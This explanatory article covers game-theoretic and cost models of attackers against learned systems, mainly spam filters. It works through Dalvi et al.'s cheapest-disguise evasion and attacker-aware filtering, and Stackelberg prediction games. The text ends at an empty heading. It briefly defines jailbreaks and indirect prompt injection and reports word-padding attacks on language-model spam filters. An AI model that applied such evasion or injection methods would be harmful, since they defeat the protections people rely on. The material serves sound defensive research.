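# Economic and game-theoretic models of attackers in machine-learning security

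## Why learned systems need a model of the attacker

Machine-learning security studies how attackers can make learned systems fail and what defenders, the people who build or run those systems, can do about it. A learned system decides by rules that a learning algorithm derived from examples. Such systems include spam filters, fraud detectors, malware scanners, face-recognition gates and, more recently, chatbots and software agents that run on large language models. Economic and game-theoretic models describe the attacker as a party with aims and a budget who watches what the defender does and reacts to it.

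Learned systems need a model of the attacker because of the usual way of building a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "spam" and "not spam".

### Training, testing and the assumption behind them

A developer collects examples, each an input x with its correct label y, and splits them into a training set and a test set. The learning algorithm uses the training set to choose a function f from inputs to labels. The developer then runs f on the test set, which played no part in that choice, and counts the mistakes. Suppose a spam filter gets 200 of 10,000 test messages wrong. Its measured error rate is 2 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true error rate is about 1.7 to 2.3 per cent.

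The "true rate" here is the rate over all messages the same source would produce, so the inference fails if future messages come from a different source. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) states this condition in the usual terms, that the examples must be independent and identically distributed. This means that they all come from one probability distribution and that no example depends on another. The standard guarantees of learning theory, the mathematics of what one can infer from samples, depend on this condition.

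A learned system's error rate in testing is a reliable guide to its later performance only if later inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the test data. An attacker can violate both conditions. They can send inputs that the source would almost never produce, such as a doctored stop sign. They can also search for a single input that the system gets wrong and send it every time. If a spam filter has a 2 per cent error rate in testing but misses a particular message, an attacker can send that message a million times and it will get through each time, so the 2 per cent rate doesn't apply to that traffic.

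Distributions also shift without an attacker, as when slang changes or shops start sending new kinds of newsletter. Engineers call this drift and handle it by collecting fresh data and retraining. Drift happens over time regardless of the classifier f, but when an attacker responds to f, the distribution becomes a function of f, written P(f). A defender who retrains on last month's spam gets a filter fitted to spam written against the old filter, and spammers then start writing against the new one. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) made this distinction early in *Adversarial Classification*, noting that methods for drift do not let the change depend on the classifier.

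Conventional software shows the same effect. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports on contests in which one side attacked programs and the other repaired them. The defender changed the source code in 117 rounds and won two. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the repair and broke in again. Rounds in the same session followed on from one another, so these results don't show how often repairs hold in general. Still, they show that testing a repair against the previous attack can reveal little about whether it will stop an attacker who has read it.

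### Kinds of attack

The US standards agency NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks on learned systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which contains most of the field's vocabulary. Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that the system misjudges it, as when a spammer breaks up a telltale word with punctuation. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained system misbehaves, for example by reporting thousands of spam messages as legitimate to a mail service that learns from users' reports.

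Model extraction means copying a model, or learning its secrets, by querying it. An attacker can use the copy to prepare for evasion because, as Goodfellow explains, inputs that fool it often fool the original too.

Two further attacks are specific to language models. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the developer's limits on the model's answers. Prompt injection exploits applications that combine their own trusted instructions with someone else's text in a single input. The attacker puts commands in the untrusted text. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the commands in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else, so the attacker does not need to use the application.

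A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Of these, knowledge varies most. A "white-box" attacker knows the model completely. The term "black-box" covers anything from no access to unlimited queries, and Goodfellow complains that papers use it inconsistently.

### A game on a tram

Game theory can describe attackers who choose inputs in response to the system. A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and each player's utility for every combination of actions. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, after subtracting costs.

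Suppose a tram has no ticket barriers and a ride costs 3 euros. A passenger caught without a ticket pays a fine of 60 euros, of which the operator keeps 10 and the city gets the rest. Checking one passenger costs the operator 2 euros.

| | Operator checks | Operator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Passenger buys a ticket** | passenger −3, operator +1 | passenger −3, operator +3 |
| **Passenger rides free** | passenger −60, operator +8 | passenger 0, operator 0 |

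A best response is the action that gives a player the highest utility against a given action by the other player. If the operator never checks, the passenger's best response is to ride free, but if the passenger always rides free, the operator does best to check. If the operator always checks, the passenger does best to buy a ticket, but if the passenger always buys, checking wastes 2 euros. No cell of the table is stable, because in each one a player would gain by switching actions.

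The game is stable only if both players use mixed strategies, meaning that they choose at random with fixed probabilities. If the operator checks with probability p, riding free costs the passenger 60p euros on average. A ticket costs 3 euros, so the passenger is indifferent at p = 1/20. If the passenger rides free with probability q, a check gains the operator 10q euros on average and costs 2 euros, so the operator is indifferent at q = 1/5. At these values neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so they form a Nash equilibrium. Passengers don't pay for a fifth of rides, and the operator earns 2.40 euros per passenger.

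If the operator announces the checking rate in advance and sticks to it, the tram becomes a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other observes and responds. At a rate just above 5 per cent, every passenger's best choice is to buy a ticket, and the operator earns almost 2.90 euros. Game theorists call this deterrence, because the attacker's best response is not to attack.

The tram game is general-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. For example, checking an honest passenger costs the operator 2 euros and benefits nobody. If checks were free and the operator kept the whole fine, every euro one side lost would go to the other, and the game would be zero-sum. Attacks on learned systems are often general-sum. Goodfellow gives the example of an attacker trying to enter a secure building by fooling its face recognition. A random misidentification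 is an error for the defender but doesn't help the attacker, who has to pass for a particular person with access.

The passenger's reasoning carries over to attackers with little change. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020), a study of attempts to fool biometric checks, writes the attacker's utility as

u = r(1 − p) − fp − c

where r is the reward for success, p the probability of detection, f the cost of failure and c the cost of making the attack. An attacker who can walk away with nothing gained or lost will attack only if u is above zero. Rearranging, detection deters once p exceeds (r − c)/(r + f). On the tram r is the 3 euros saved, f is 57 (a caught passenger pays 60 where an honest one pays 3) and c is zero, which gives 5 per cent again. A defender can thus deter with a detector that misses most attacks, provided failure hurts enough. And if the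 attack costs as much as it could bring in, any chance of detection at all is enough.

### Security as a matter of cost

Much practical security assumes something close to that last possibility. Vanderbilt University's *Final Report* (2020) on a US government workshop about artificial intelligence and cybersecurity describes traditional defence as trying either to eliminate vulnerabilities or to raise the cost of an attack.

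The classic text of security economics makes a broader claim. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, a talk from December 2001, argued that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to technical weakness. The evidence came from cash machines. In the United States a bank had to show that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible, and the banks there grew careless until epidemics of fraud caught up with them. US banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. (Looking back in 2012, Anderson, in *Security Economics*, called the story of the field's birth more complex than one talk.)

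In the 2001 talk, Anderson also compares the effort required of attackers and defenders. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, each of which surfaces on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, but has only a 1 per cent chance of finding the attacker's bug. Anderson gives these figures as 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, but the stated inputs yield the lower ones, so the imbalance is worse than Anderson suggests. Defenders can escape it in some cases, such as when a single fix removes a whole family of bugs, but the number of flaws removed is a poor measure of the security gained.

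Besides costing money, defences can cause errors on harmless inputs. A stricter filter produces more false positives, harmless inputs that it treats as attacks. Adversarial training, training on inputs altered to cause the most error within a set limit, tends to lower clean accuracy, the share of untampered inputs that the system gets right. Suppose a fraction a of all inputs are attacks and all errors are equally harmful. The hardened model is then the better choice only if a times the accuracy it gains under attack exceeds (1 − a) times the accuracy it loses on clean inputs. Goodfellow calculated a break-even point of about 7.1 per cent for one hardened image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If attacks make up a smaller share of inputs, the undefended model makes fewer mistakes. The true break-even point may be higher, because a stronger attack than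 the one tested could lower the hardened model's accuracy further.

### The argument for using the tools together

These pieces combine into an argument about how to analyse the security of a learned system:

1. Both sides work from limited evidence. The defender has samples of past inputs, and the attacker has whatever the system's answers give away. Learning theory describes what each can infer.
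2. The inputs that arrive after deployment depend on the system deployed, because attackers observe it and respond. Game theory describes such responses.
3. Attackers tend to make the responses that pay, and every defence costs the defender something. Only an account of costs on both sides can tell which attacks and which defences are worth making.
4. An analysis that lacks one of these tools has to fill the gap with an assumption, and the assumption is often false.
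5. The analysis should therefore use learning theory, game theory and cost accounting together.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Learning theory alone relies on the assumption that future inputs resemble past ones, and attackers deliberately make them differ.

Game theory doesn't supply the players' utilities, but its predictions depend on them. If the tram operator kept all 60 euros of the fine instead of 10, equilibrium fare-dodging would fall from one ride in five to one in thirty, even though everyone had the same options as before. Many game models also assume that players know each other's utilities, whereas a real attacker has to learn how the filter behaves by querying it repeatedly.

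Cost accounting alone must treat the attack rate as given. Goodfellow concedes this limitation of the 7.1 per cent figure, since weaker models may draw more attacks. Suppose the hardened model deters every attacker. The attack rate drops to zero, so the calculation now favours the undefended model. The defender switches back, and the attackers return. This is the same cycle as in the tram example, and escaping it requires a game-theoretic model of how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

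Goodfellow argued that studying machine learning under attack requires a formal game, with actions and costs for both sides. Dalvi and colleagues had already combined a game with an account of costs. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) lists the attacker's costs in detail, including the hours spent scouting a target they may never attack and the fee a provider charges per prediction. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) applies the same reward-minus-cost calculation to poisoned training data. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies it to a defender who commits to a security budget before the attacker decides how hard to search.

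The 2019 workshop gives some support to the premises but doesn't support the conclusion. According to Vanderbilt University, the participants wanted common and precise definitions of the attacker, which they thought had enabled advances in cryptography but were missing in AI. They asked for research on how AI "alters attack economics". They also judged game models that assume near-perfect information inadequate, because attackers and defenders observe so little of each other. But the remarks on economics and games were about using AI to defend computer networks, and the participants never proposed combining the three approaches.

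The premise about costs draws the most objections. One is that attackers may not calculate at all. The argument still holds if attackers are often irrational, because it only requires that higher costs deter some of them. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) lists models of less rational players, who settle for a good-enough option or follow rules of thumb.

A more serious objection is that security should assume the worst possible attacker, one who knows everything, has unlimited resources and wants only the defender's loss. This too is a model of the attacker, a zero-sum game in which attacks cost nothing. Its advantage is that a defence that withstands this attacker also withstands weaker ones, so the defender doesn't have to estimate an attacker's budget. That may be reason enough to use it where a single successful attack would be ruinous. Elsewhere, the assumption can be expensive.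 *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that an attacker with complete knowledge of a system probably has easier ways to do harm than fooling its model, though it grants that an error an attacker engineers may cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one. And for a system too large to make flawless, a worst-case analysis doesn't distinguish a defence that takes an attacker an hour to defeat from one that takes a year.

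## The basic game: an attacker who pays to change inputs

Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model assigns a cost to every move in the contest between a classifier and the people trying to evade it. An input x is a list of features x₁ to xₙ. For an email, each feature might record whether a particular word occurs. Inputs are either malicious (+) or innocent (−), and the attacker can alter only the malicious ones. The attacker chooses a rule A that turns each malicious input x into A(x), which may be x itself. The defender chooses a classifier C, which labels each input it receives.

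### What each side pays and gains

The defender pays Vᵢ to measure feature i and may decide that some features aren't worth measuring. Looking up words in an email costs almost nothing, but in counter-terrorism a measurement can require many staff and expensive equipment. The defender receives a utility u_D(label, truth) for each decision, positive for correct labels and negative for errors.

The attacker pays Wᵢ to change feature i from one value to another, and the prices of all the changes add up to W(x, A(x)). If the classifier labels a malicious input innocent, the attacker receives u_A(−, +). Innocent inputs bring the attacker nothing, however the classifier labels them. Each side wants to maximise its expected utility:

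U_D = Σ P(x, y) · [u_D(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ]

U_A = Σ P(x, y) · [u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

The outer sums run over all inputs x and classes y, weighted by how often each pair would occur without tampering. The inner sum in the first formula covers the features the classifier measures. Both formulas contain C(A(x)), the label given to the altered input, so each side's best choice depends on the other's. The game is general-sum because the defender doesn't gain what the attacker spends on changes, and the attacker gains nothing from a false positive.

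For spam filters, the largest penalty in the model is usually for false positives. Fawcett (2003) explains in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that a missed spam message is slightly irritating, whereas a filter that deletes a legitimate message may destroy something important without a trace. Even a filter that only moves suspected spam to a folder loses much of its value if users have to search the folder for real mail.

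### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues let the defender start with naive Bayes, then the standard spam filter. It treats words as independent of each other within each class and adds up the evidence from each:

score(x) = ln[P(+)/P(−)] + Σ ln[P(xᵢ|+)/P(xᵢ|−)]

The score is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold, which depends on the defender's utilities:

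threshold = ln{[u_D(−, −) − u_D(+, −)] / [u_D(+, +) − u_D(−, +)]}

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a false positive −10. The fraction is then 11/2, so the filter blocks a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not, which means a spam probability above about 85 per cent. If a false positive is worth −1,000 instead, the probability must be above 99.8 per cent.

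A spammer can lower a message's score by adding words that are more common in legitimate mail than in spam. If a word occurs in 10 per cent of legitimate messages and 1 per cent of spam, adding it lowers the score by about 2.4. To get through, the spammer must lower the score by at least the gap between it and the threshold. The spammer therefore looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain from getting through.

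Suppose a message has a gap of 3 and the spammer can add any of three words, which lower the score by 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and cost 1 each. No single word closes the gap, and the only pair that does is the first two, which together lower the score by 3.5. The cheapest evasion therefore costs 2. A spammer who gains 20 from a delivered message adds both words and keeps 18, but one who gains only 1.5 leaves the message unchanged, and the filter blocks it.

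When all words cost the same, the spammer can minimize the total cost by adding the most effective ones first. If costs differ, starting with the word that lowers the score most per unit of cost doesn't always minimize the total. Suppose the gap is still 3, one word lowers the score by 2 at a cost of 1, and another lowers it by 3 at a cost of 2. The first word has more effect per unit of cost, but a spammer who starts with it must also add the second, for a total cost of 3. The second word alone would close the gap at a cost of 2.

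This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker picks the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. Here the spammer must reach a required total at the lowest price. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Trying every combination of 1,000 words would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ checks.

Dynamic programming avoids most of that work by solving small versions of the problem and reusing the answers. The attacker first rounds all scores to whole units. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least w units using only the first i words. Either word i is left out, at a cost of F(i − 1, w), or the attacker pays for it and needs the earlier words to supply only the remainder. F(i, w) is the cheaper of the two. In units of 0.5, the example has a gap of 6 and words worth 4, 3 and 1:

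| Words available | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 | w = 5 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | impossible | impossible |
| First two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right-hand cell of the table holds the answer. With 1,000 words and a gap of 300 units, the table has 300,000 cells, and each takes a couple of steps to fill. Rounding makes the answer approximate, but the attacker can make the error as small as they like by using finer units. The attacker can also skip the table when the gap is clearly too large to close at a profit. For example, if no word lowers the score by more than 2 per unit of cost, an attacker who gains 20 can't profitably close a gap above 40.

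### Minimum evasion cost as a measure of security

Defenders can also use the cost of the cheapest disguise to measure how much protection a detector gives. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, computed it for detectors of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Their data described 11,055 sites by 30 features, each with up to three values. They assigned a cost of 1 or 2 units to changes to a page's surface, reasoning that an attacker can make them within a day, and 4 or 8 to changes to such things as the domain's age or traffic, which take weeks or months. Some of the detectors do not add up separate pieces of evidence as naive Bayes does, so for each site the researchers tried combinations of changes, starting with the cheapest, until one got past the detector.

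The four detectors ranged from a simple linear model to large collections of decision trees, and their accuracy on unaltered data ranged from 92.7 to 96.5 per cent. The median evasion cost was 2 for all of them. Three surface features accounted for more than 80 per cent of the changes: where the page's links point, where its forms send data, and the state of its security certificate. The medians are identical partly because costs come in whole units; the middle half of cases ran from 1 to 2 for the linear model and from 2 to 3 for two of the others. But in the one model on which Allagan and colleagues tried it, doubling the cost of surface changes doubled the median, while doubling the cost of the expensive features left it unchanged.

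They also tried a detector with only eight features, mostly the expensive kind, but kept the certificate among them. The median stayed at 2, because nearly every evasion began by fixing the certificate, which an attacker can get for free. When they also ruled out making the expensive features look fully legitimate, 17 to 19 per cent of sites became impossible to disguise, but only for the three tree-based models. Accuracy on untouched data fell to about 90 per cent. The prices are the researchers' estimates and the data are old, so the figure of 2 is weak evidence about phishing today. The dependence on the cheapest effective change should hold more widely, since an attacker has no reason to pay more.

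Research on evasion mostly moved from such prices to limits on mathematical distance after researchers discovered that tiny changes to images fool neural networks. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, describe this shift and argue for a return to costs where data come in tables, as in fraud detection. Changing a payment from an Android phone to an iPhone has a price, but it makes little sense to ask whether the change is "imperceptible". They also let the attacker's gain vary between inputs, since a fraudulent payment of $2,000 justifies more spending on disguise than one of $200.

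### Reasoning backwards from a message

A defender who knows how the attacker chooses disguises can work out which original messages might lie behind the one that has arrived. Of the probabilities that naive Bayes uses, tampering changes only one, the probability of seeing a given message x′ among spam. Its new value is

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The defender adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the attacker would send as x′. The sum includes x′ itself only if the attacker would send it unchanged, either because naive Bayes already lets it through or because disguising it would cost too much.

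Suppose that 200 in a million spam messages carry an advertisement for pills, and one in a million carries the same advertisement plus the words "workshop" and "grammar". Five in a million legitimate messages also contain the longer text. If half of all mail is spam, a naive Bayes filter calculates the odds of spam as 1 to 5 for the longer message and delivers it. But if adding those two words is the cheapest way to disguise the advertisement, every spammer who would have sent the plain version will send the longer one instead. The odds then become 201 to 5, or about 40 to 1, and the defender should block the longer message.

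Checking every possible original would take far too long, so Dalvi and colleagues narrow the search by using the fact that an attacker who pays for each word won't add one that isn't needed. If the defender removes a word from x′ and the score stays below the threshold, that word can't have been part of a cheapest disguise. In the example with a gap of 3, the disguised message ends up 0.5 below the threshold, and removing either added word takes it back above. If the message had also contained the word worth 0.5, the defender could have ruled that word out. In the experiments, it was enough to consider originals that differed from x′ by a single change, and the filter took less than 5 milliseconds per message on average.

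The same reasoning lets the defender accept some legitimate messages that would otherwise be blocked. If naive Bayes would block a message that a spammer could have profitably disguised, the defender concludes that no spammer sent it, because a spammer would have disguised it.

### The Ling-Spam experiment

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. The simulated attacker gained 20 from each delivered spam message and could disguise messages in one of three ways. In the first, the attacker added words at a cost of 1 each. In the second, added words cost 0.1 per character. In the third, the attacker replaced words with synonyms from a lexical database at a cost of 1 each. The defender's utilities were the same as in the threshold example, with false-positive penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000.

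| Filter and mail | Spam missed, penalty 10 | Spam missed, penalty 1,000 | False positives, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, untouched | 94 | 165 | 2 |
| Naive Bayes, words added | 481 | 481 | 2 |
| Attacker-aware, words added | 93 | 164 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes, priced by character | 477 | 477 | 2 |
| Attacker-aware, priced by character | 94 | 165 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 | 414 | 2 |
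| Attacker-aware, synonyms | 164 | 229 | 1 |

Once the attacker could add words, naive Bayes was worse than no filter, since it stopped no spam and still blocked two legitimate messages. The attacker-aware filter missed almost exactly as many spam messages as naive Bayes had before the attack. This is probably because the 94 messages naive Bayes originally missed needed no disguise, so the backward reasoning had no changes to undo. Replacing words with synonyms worked less well for the attacker, because few words have many synonyms, but the defender also recovered less of the loss.

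These results depend on favourable conditions for both sides. The attacker knew the filter exactly, and the legitimate mail was all about linguistics, which made innocent-looking words easy to find. A less informed attack on other data did less damage. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reviews an early test on Hotmail data in which adding a fairly small number of words got about half of the blocked spam through. The defender in the 2004 experiment knew the attacker's costs and gains exactly and faced an attacker who behaved just as the model predicts.

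The attack still works against newer filters. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained two small language models, GPT-2 and BERT, as spam filters and attacked them with words chosen to fool a different classifier. On the Ling-Spam dataset, adding 23 words after the first sentence raised the share of missed spam from at most 11 per cent to between 31 and 47 per cent. Adding the same words at the start got every spam message through, but the filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or word fragments), so the added words pushed most of the spam beyond that limit. Words added at the end had little effect, partly because of the same limit, so this result is weak evidence that the filters can resist the attack.

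### Why repeated play never settled

In the experiment so far, each side moves once. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point out in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* that these are only the first two steps of a longer exchange, and that the attacker doesn't respond to the improved filter. Dalvi and colleagues also simulated more rounds. In each round, the attacker fitted a new naive Bayes model to the decisions of the defender's latest filter and added the words that looked most innocent under that model. The defender then adapted again.

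The attacker-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the defender's utility alternated between two values. Suppose "workshop" is among the most innocent-looking words in the first round. Spammers add it to their messages, so it counts as a common spam word in the next model, and the spammers switch to other words. "Workshop" then disappears from spam, so it counts as innocent again in the following model, and the spammers return to it.

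Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, later proved that a similar cycle can occur in a zero-sum game. The attacker can shift every feature by up to a fixed amount ε at no cost. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, and ε is 0.5. If the classifier gives the feature positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.2 and 0.2, which reverses their order. A classifier trained on the shifted data gives the feature negative weight, so the attacker shifts the averages in the opposite direction, and retraining makes the weight positive again. With enough such features, training never converges, even though the game has an equilibrium in which the classifier ignores them.

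The cycles occur because each side responds only to the opponent's latest move. Li and Vorobeychik's retraining method keeps every earlier evasion in the training data and adds new ones until the attacker produces nothing new. If spammers stop using the word "workshop", for example, their old emails stay in the training data, so the defender has less reason to trust the word. The process must end if the number of possible inputs is finite, and it took between 5 and 20 rounds in Li and Vorobeychik's experiments.

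### Limits of the model

Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows all of the other's parameters. They call this unlikely in practice but think that each side can usually make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek (*Adversarial Learning*, 2005) rejected the assumption for the attacker and studied attackers who have to learn about the classifier. The defender, in turn, can badly misjudge how much a change hurts the attacker. The model penalizes the attacker for each added word, but Fawcett describes spammers who avoided almost all of that penalty by hiding padding in the message's code, where readers never saw it.

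*Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the defender's exact knowledge with probabilities. The defender samples many possible attackers, with different gains, costs and beliefs, and counts how often they would have turned each possible original message into the one that arrived. Those frequencies become weights in the backward sum. The method was tested on 4,601 emails, with an attacker who could add one word to each spam message. Its accuracy on the attacked mail was above 90 per cent, higher than that of naive Bayes on untouched mail. When the attacker's beliefs differed from what the defender expected, accuracy stayed above 87 per cent, and the method did better than a version that assumed exact knowledge. The computation required grows quickly with the number of words an attacker may add, because there are many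 more possible originals to consider.

The 2004 model also doesn't give a general way to find an equilibrium. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible, and that the time needed to find it grows only polynomially with the number of possible messages. But n yes-or-no features allow 2ⁿ possible messages, and a classifier can label each in two ways. Five features allow 32 messages and more than 4 billion classifiers, and a real filter uses hundreds of words as features. The calculation would also require the exact probability of every message, which neither side has.

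Real attackers don't always play optimally, and Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that standard game theory offers no guidance when they don't. In the earlier example, the message has a gap of 3 and its cheapest disguise costs 2. Suppose the defender believes that spammers gain 20, but this spammer gains only 1.5 or is lazy, and so sends the message undisguised. Naive Bayes would block it, but the attacker-aware filter delivers it because it assumes any spammer would have disguised it.

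Kireev and colleagues note that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs if the system withstands every attack within the corresponding budget. The 2004 filter lacks that protection because it treats the absence of a disguise as evidence that a message is legitimate. A defender could restore the protection in this case by blocking every message that either the 2004 filter or naive Bayes blocks. On Ling-Spam with added words, that would have brought back naive Bayes's two false positives out of 2,412 legitimate messages.

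## Order of moves, equilibrium and randomised defence

In Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, the filter and the spammers took turns, and the contest never settled. Whether such a contest has a stable outcome, and how much the defender loses, depends on who moves first, what the other side can see, and whether the players can choose at random.

### A filter with two settings

Suppose an attacker can choose between a strong attack worth 10 and a mild one worth 4. The defender can run a lax filter, which stops neither, or a strict one, which stops only the strong attack. The strict filter costs the defender 3 in false positives, and an attacker it catches pays a fine of 2, which the defender doesn't collect. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains from an attack that gets through.

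| | Lax filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong attack** | attacker 10, defender −10 | attacker −2, defender −3 |
| **Mild attack** | attacker 4, defender −4 | attacker 4, defender −7 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the filter is lax, the attacker uses the strong attack, so the defender switches to the strict filter. The attacker then switches to the mild attack, and since the strict filter doesn't stop mild attacks, the defender goes back to the lax one.

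If neither side sees the other's choice, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. When the defender is strict with probability s, a strong attack earns the attacker 10(1 − s) − 2s on average, while a mild one always earns 4. The attacker is indifferent at s = 1/2. When the attacker chooses the strong attack with probability q, the defender's average loss is 10q + 4(1 − q) with the lax filter and 3q + 7(1 − q) with the strict one. These are equal at q = 3/10, where the defender loses 5.8 on average with either filter.

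If the defender chooses first, in public, and has to pick one setting, it picks strict. The attacker responds with the mild attack, and the loss is 7. That is worse than 5.8, so being observed hurts a defender who can't randomise. If the defender instead announces the same half-and-half policy as before, the attacker is indifferent, and if it chooses the mild attack, the loss is the average of 4 and 7, which is 5.5. The defender can avoid relying on that tie by announcing 51 per cent strict, which makes the mild attack the attacker's only best response, for a loss of 5.53.

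Commitment helps because a defender whose filter is strict half the time loses 6.5 on average to a strong attack and only 5.5 to a mild one. In the simultaneous game, some attacks have to be strong, since otherwise the defender would drop the strict filter. A defender bound by a public promise can't drop it, so every attack can be mild in equilibrium. Attackers have to believe the promise, though, because once every attack is mild, the defender could reduce its average loss from 5.5 to 4 by secretly going lax, until attackers noticed.

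If the attacker moves first and the defender sees the attack before setting the filter, the defender would respond to a strong attack with the strict filter. The attacker therefore chooses a mild attack, the defender uses the lax filter, and the loss is 4. With the same payoffs, the loss ranges from 4 to 7, depending only on the order of moves and whether the defender can randomise.

### When neither side sees the other's move

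Real filters have thousands of settings. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied a filter that gives each message x a score w·x, where w is a list of weights, and blocks messages with positive scores. The defender chooses w. At the same time, the attacker chooses how to turn each training message x into an altered version x′. Each side minimises a cost:

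defender: average loss from misjudged messages + (ρ_D/2) · ‖w‖²

attacker: average loss from high scores + (ρ_A/2) · average of ‖x′ − x‖²

The term ‖w‖² penalises large weights, which stops the filter from relying too heavily on a few words. This standard technique is called regularisation. The attacker's second term penalises altering messages, and ρ_A sets the strength of that penalty. As in Dalvi and colleagues' model, the attacker's penalty makes the game general-sum.

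At least one equilibrium exists if the loss functions are smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) and each side chooses from a bounded set that is also convex (without gaps or dents). But there may be several equilibria, and if the defender plays its strategy from one while the attacker plays its strategy from another, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer therefore looked for conditions under which only one equilibrium exists.

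The most restrictive condition is that the two loss functions have the same curvature at every score. The penalties must also be large enough in combination. For the version built on logistic regression, a common linear classifier, with all messages weighted equally, ρ_D · ρ_A ≥ 1 is enough. So if messages are easy to alter, the defender has to keep the weights smaller to be sure of a single equilibrium. A large weight gives the attacker a strong reason to change the corresponding word, and a small penalty lets them do so, so each side's reactions amplify the other's.

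Kanzow found an error in the proof of a 2009 version of this theorem, and the 2012 conditions replace the original ones. In experiments, searches from random starting points reached the same equilibrium whenever the bound held, and also when the product fell short of it by a factor of up to four. With larger shortfalls, some searches did not converge or moved towards different equilibria.

The researchers then trained filters on 400 emails each and simulated an attacker who plays the equilibrium. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that were spam; a perfect filter scores 1. On mail from an email provider, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 on untouched messages and 0.912 under attack. The equilibrium version scored 0.924 and 0.925, which is 0.033 lower without an attack but only 0.013 higher under one. The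 trade-off was better on mail from public mailing lists, where the equilibrium version scored 0.003 lower without an attack and 0.018 higher under one.

On real mail that arrived after the training period, the equilibrium version did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and worse in 5. The advantage shrank with more training data, and training took up to 150 times as long. Nobody knows what strategy the real spammers followed, so the result shows that it helps to expect some change in the spam, but not that spammers play an equilibrium.

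### When the defender commits first

An attacker who can test messages against the filter can learn about it before choosing an attack. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, warn that the equilibrium of the simultaneous game may then be a poor choice for the defender. In their model, the defender chooses the weights w first and the attacker responds. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible w, then picks the w that gives the defender the lowest loss.

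Nested problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer avoid the difficulty by pricing changes by squared distance and letting the attacker move messages freely in the space of features. The attacker's best response is then to shift every message directly against the filter's weights:

x′ = x − t·w

The shift t is larger when the penalty for changes is smaller. Substituting this formula into the defender's cost function leaves one ordinary optimisation problem, for which standard software can find at least a local optimum.

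In the simplest case, the attacker's loss rises in proportion to the score and t is the same for every message. The solution is then a known classifier, a support vector machine with uneven margins. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary and tries to leave a gap, called a margin, on each side. Here the margin is wider on the spam side, which leaves room for spam to become more like legitimate mail, and it widens as messages become easier to change.

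On the same four collections of email, the best of these filters beat ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and lost in 5, but it beat the simultaneous-game filter in only 16 and lost in 14. On these data, a defender gained a good deal by expecting the attacker to react, but hardly anything by assuming one order of moves rather than the other.

The order should matter more when attackers can study a defence at leisure. For example, an attacker can buy a malware scanner and test files on it until one passes. Simultaneous play fits better when attackers see little of the current system. Brückner and colleagues point out that neither email providers nor credit card companies publish full accounts of their security measures, so a model in which the attacker knows everything is usually pessimistic.

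### When the attacker moves first

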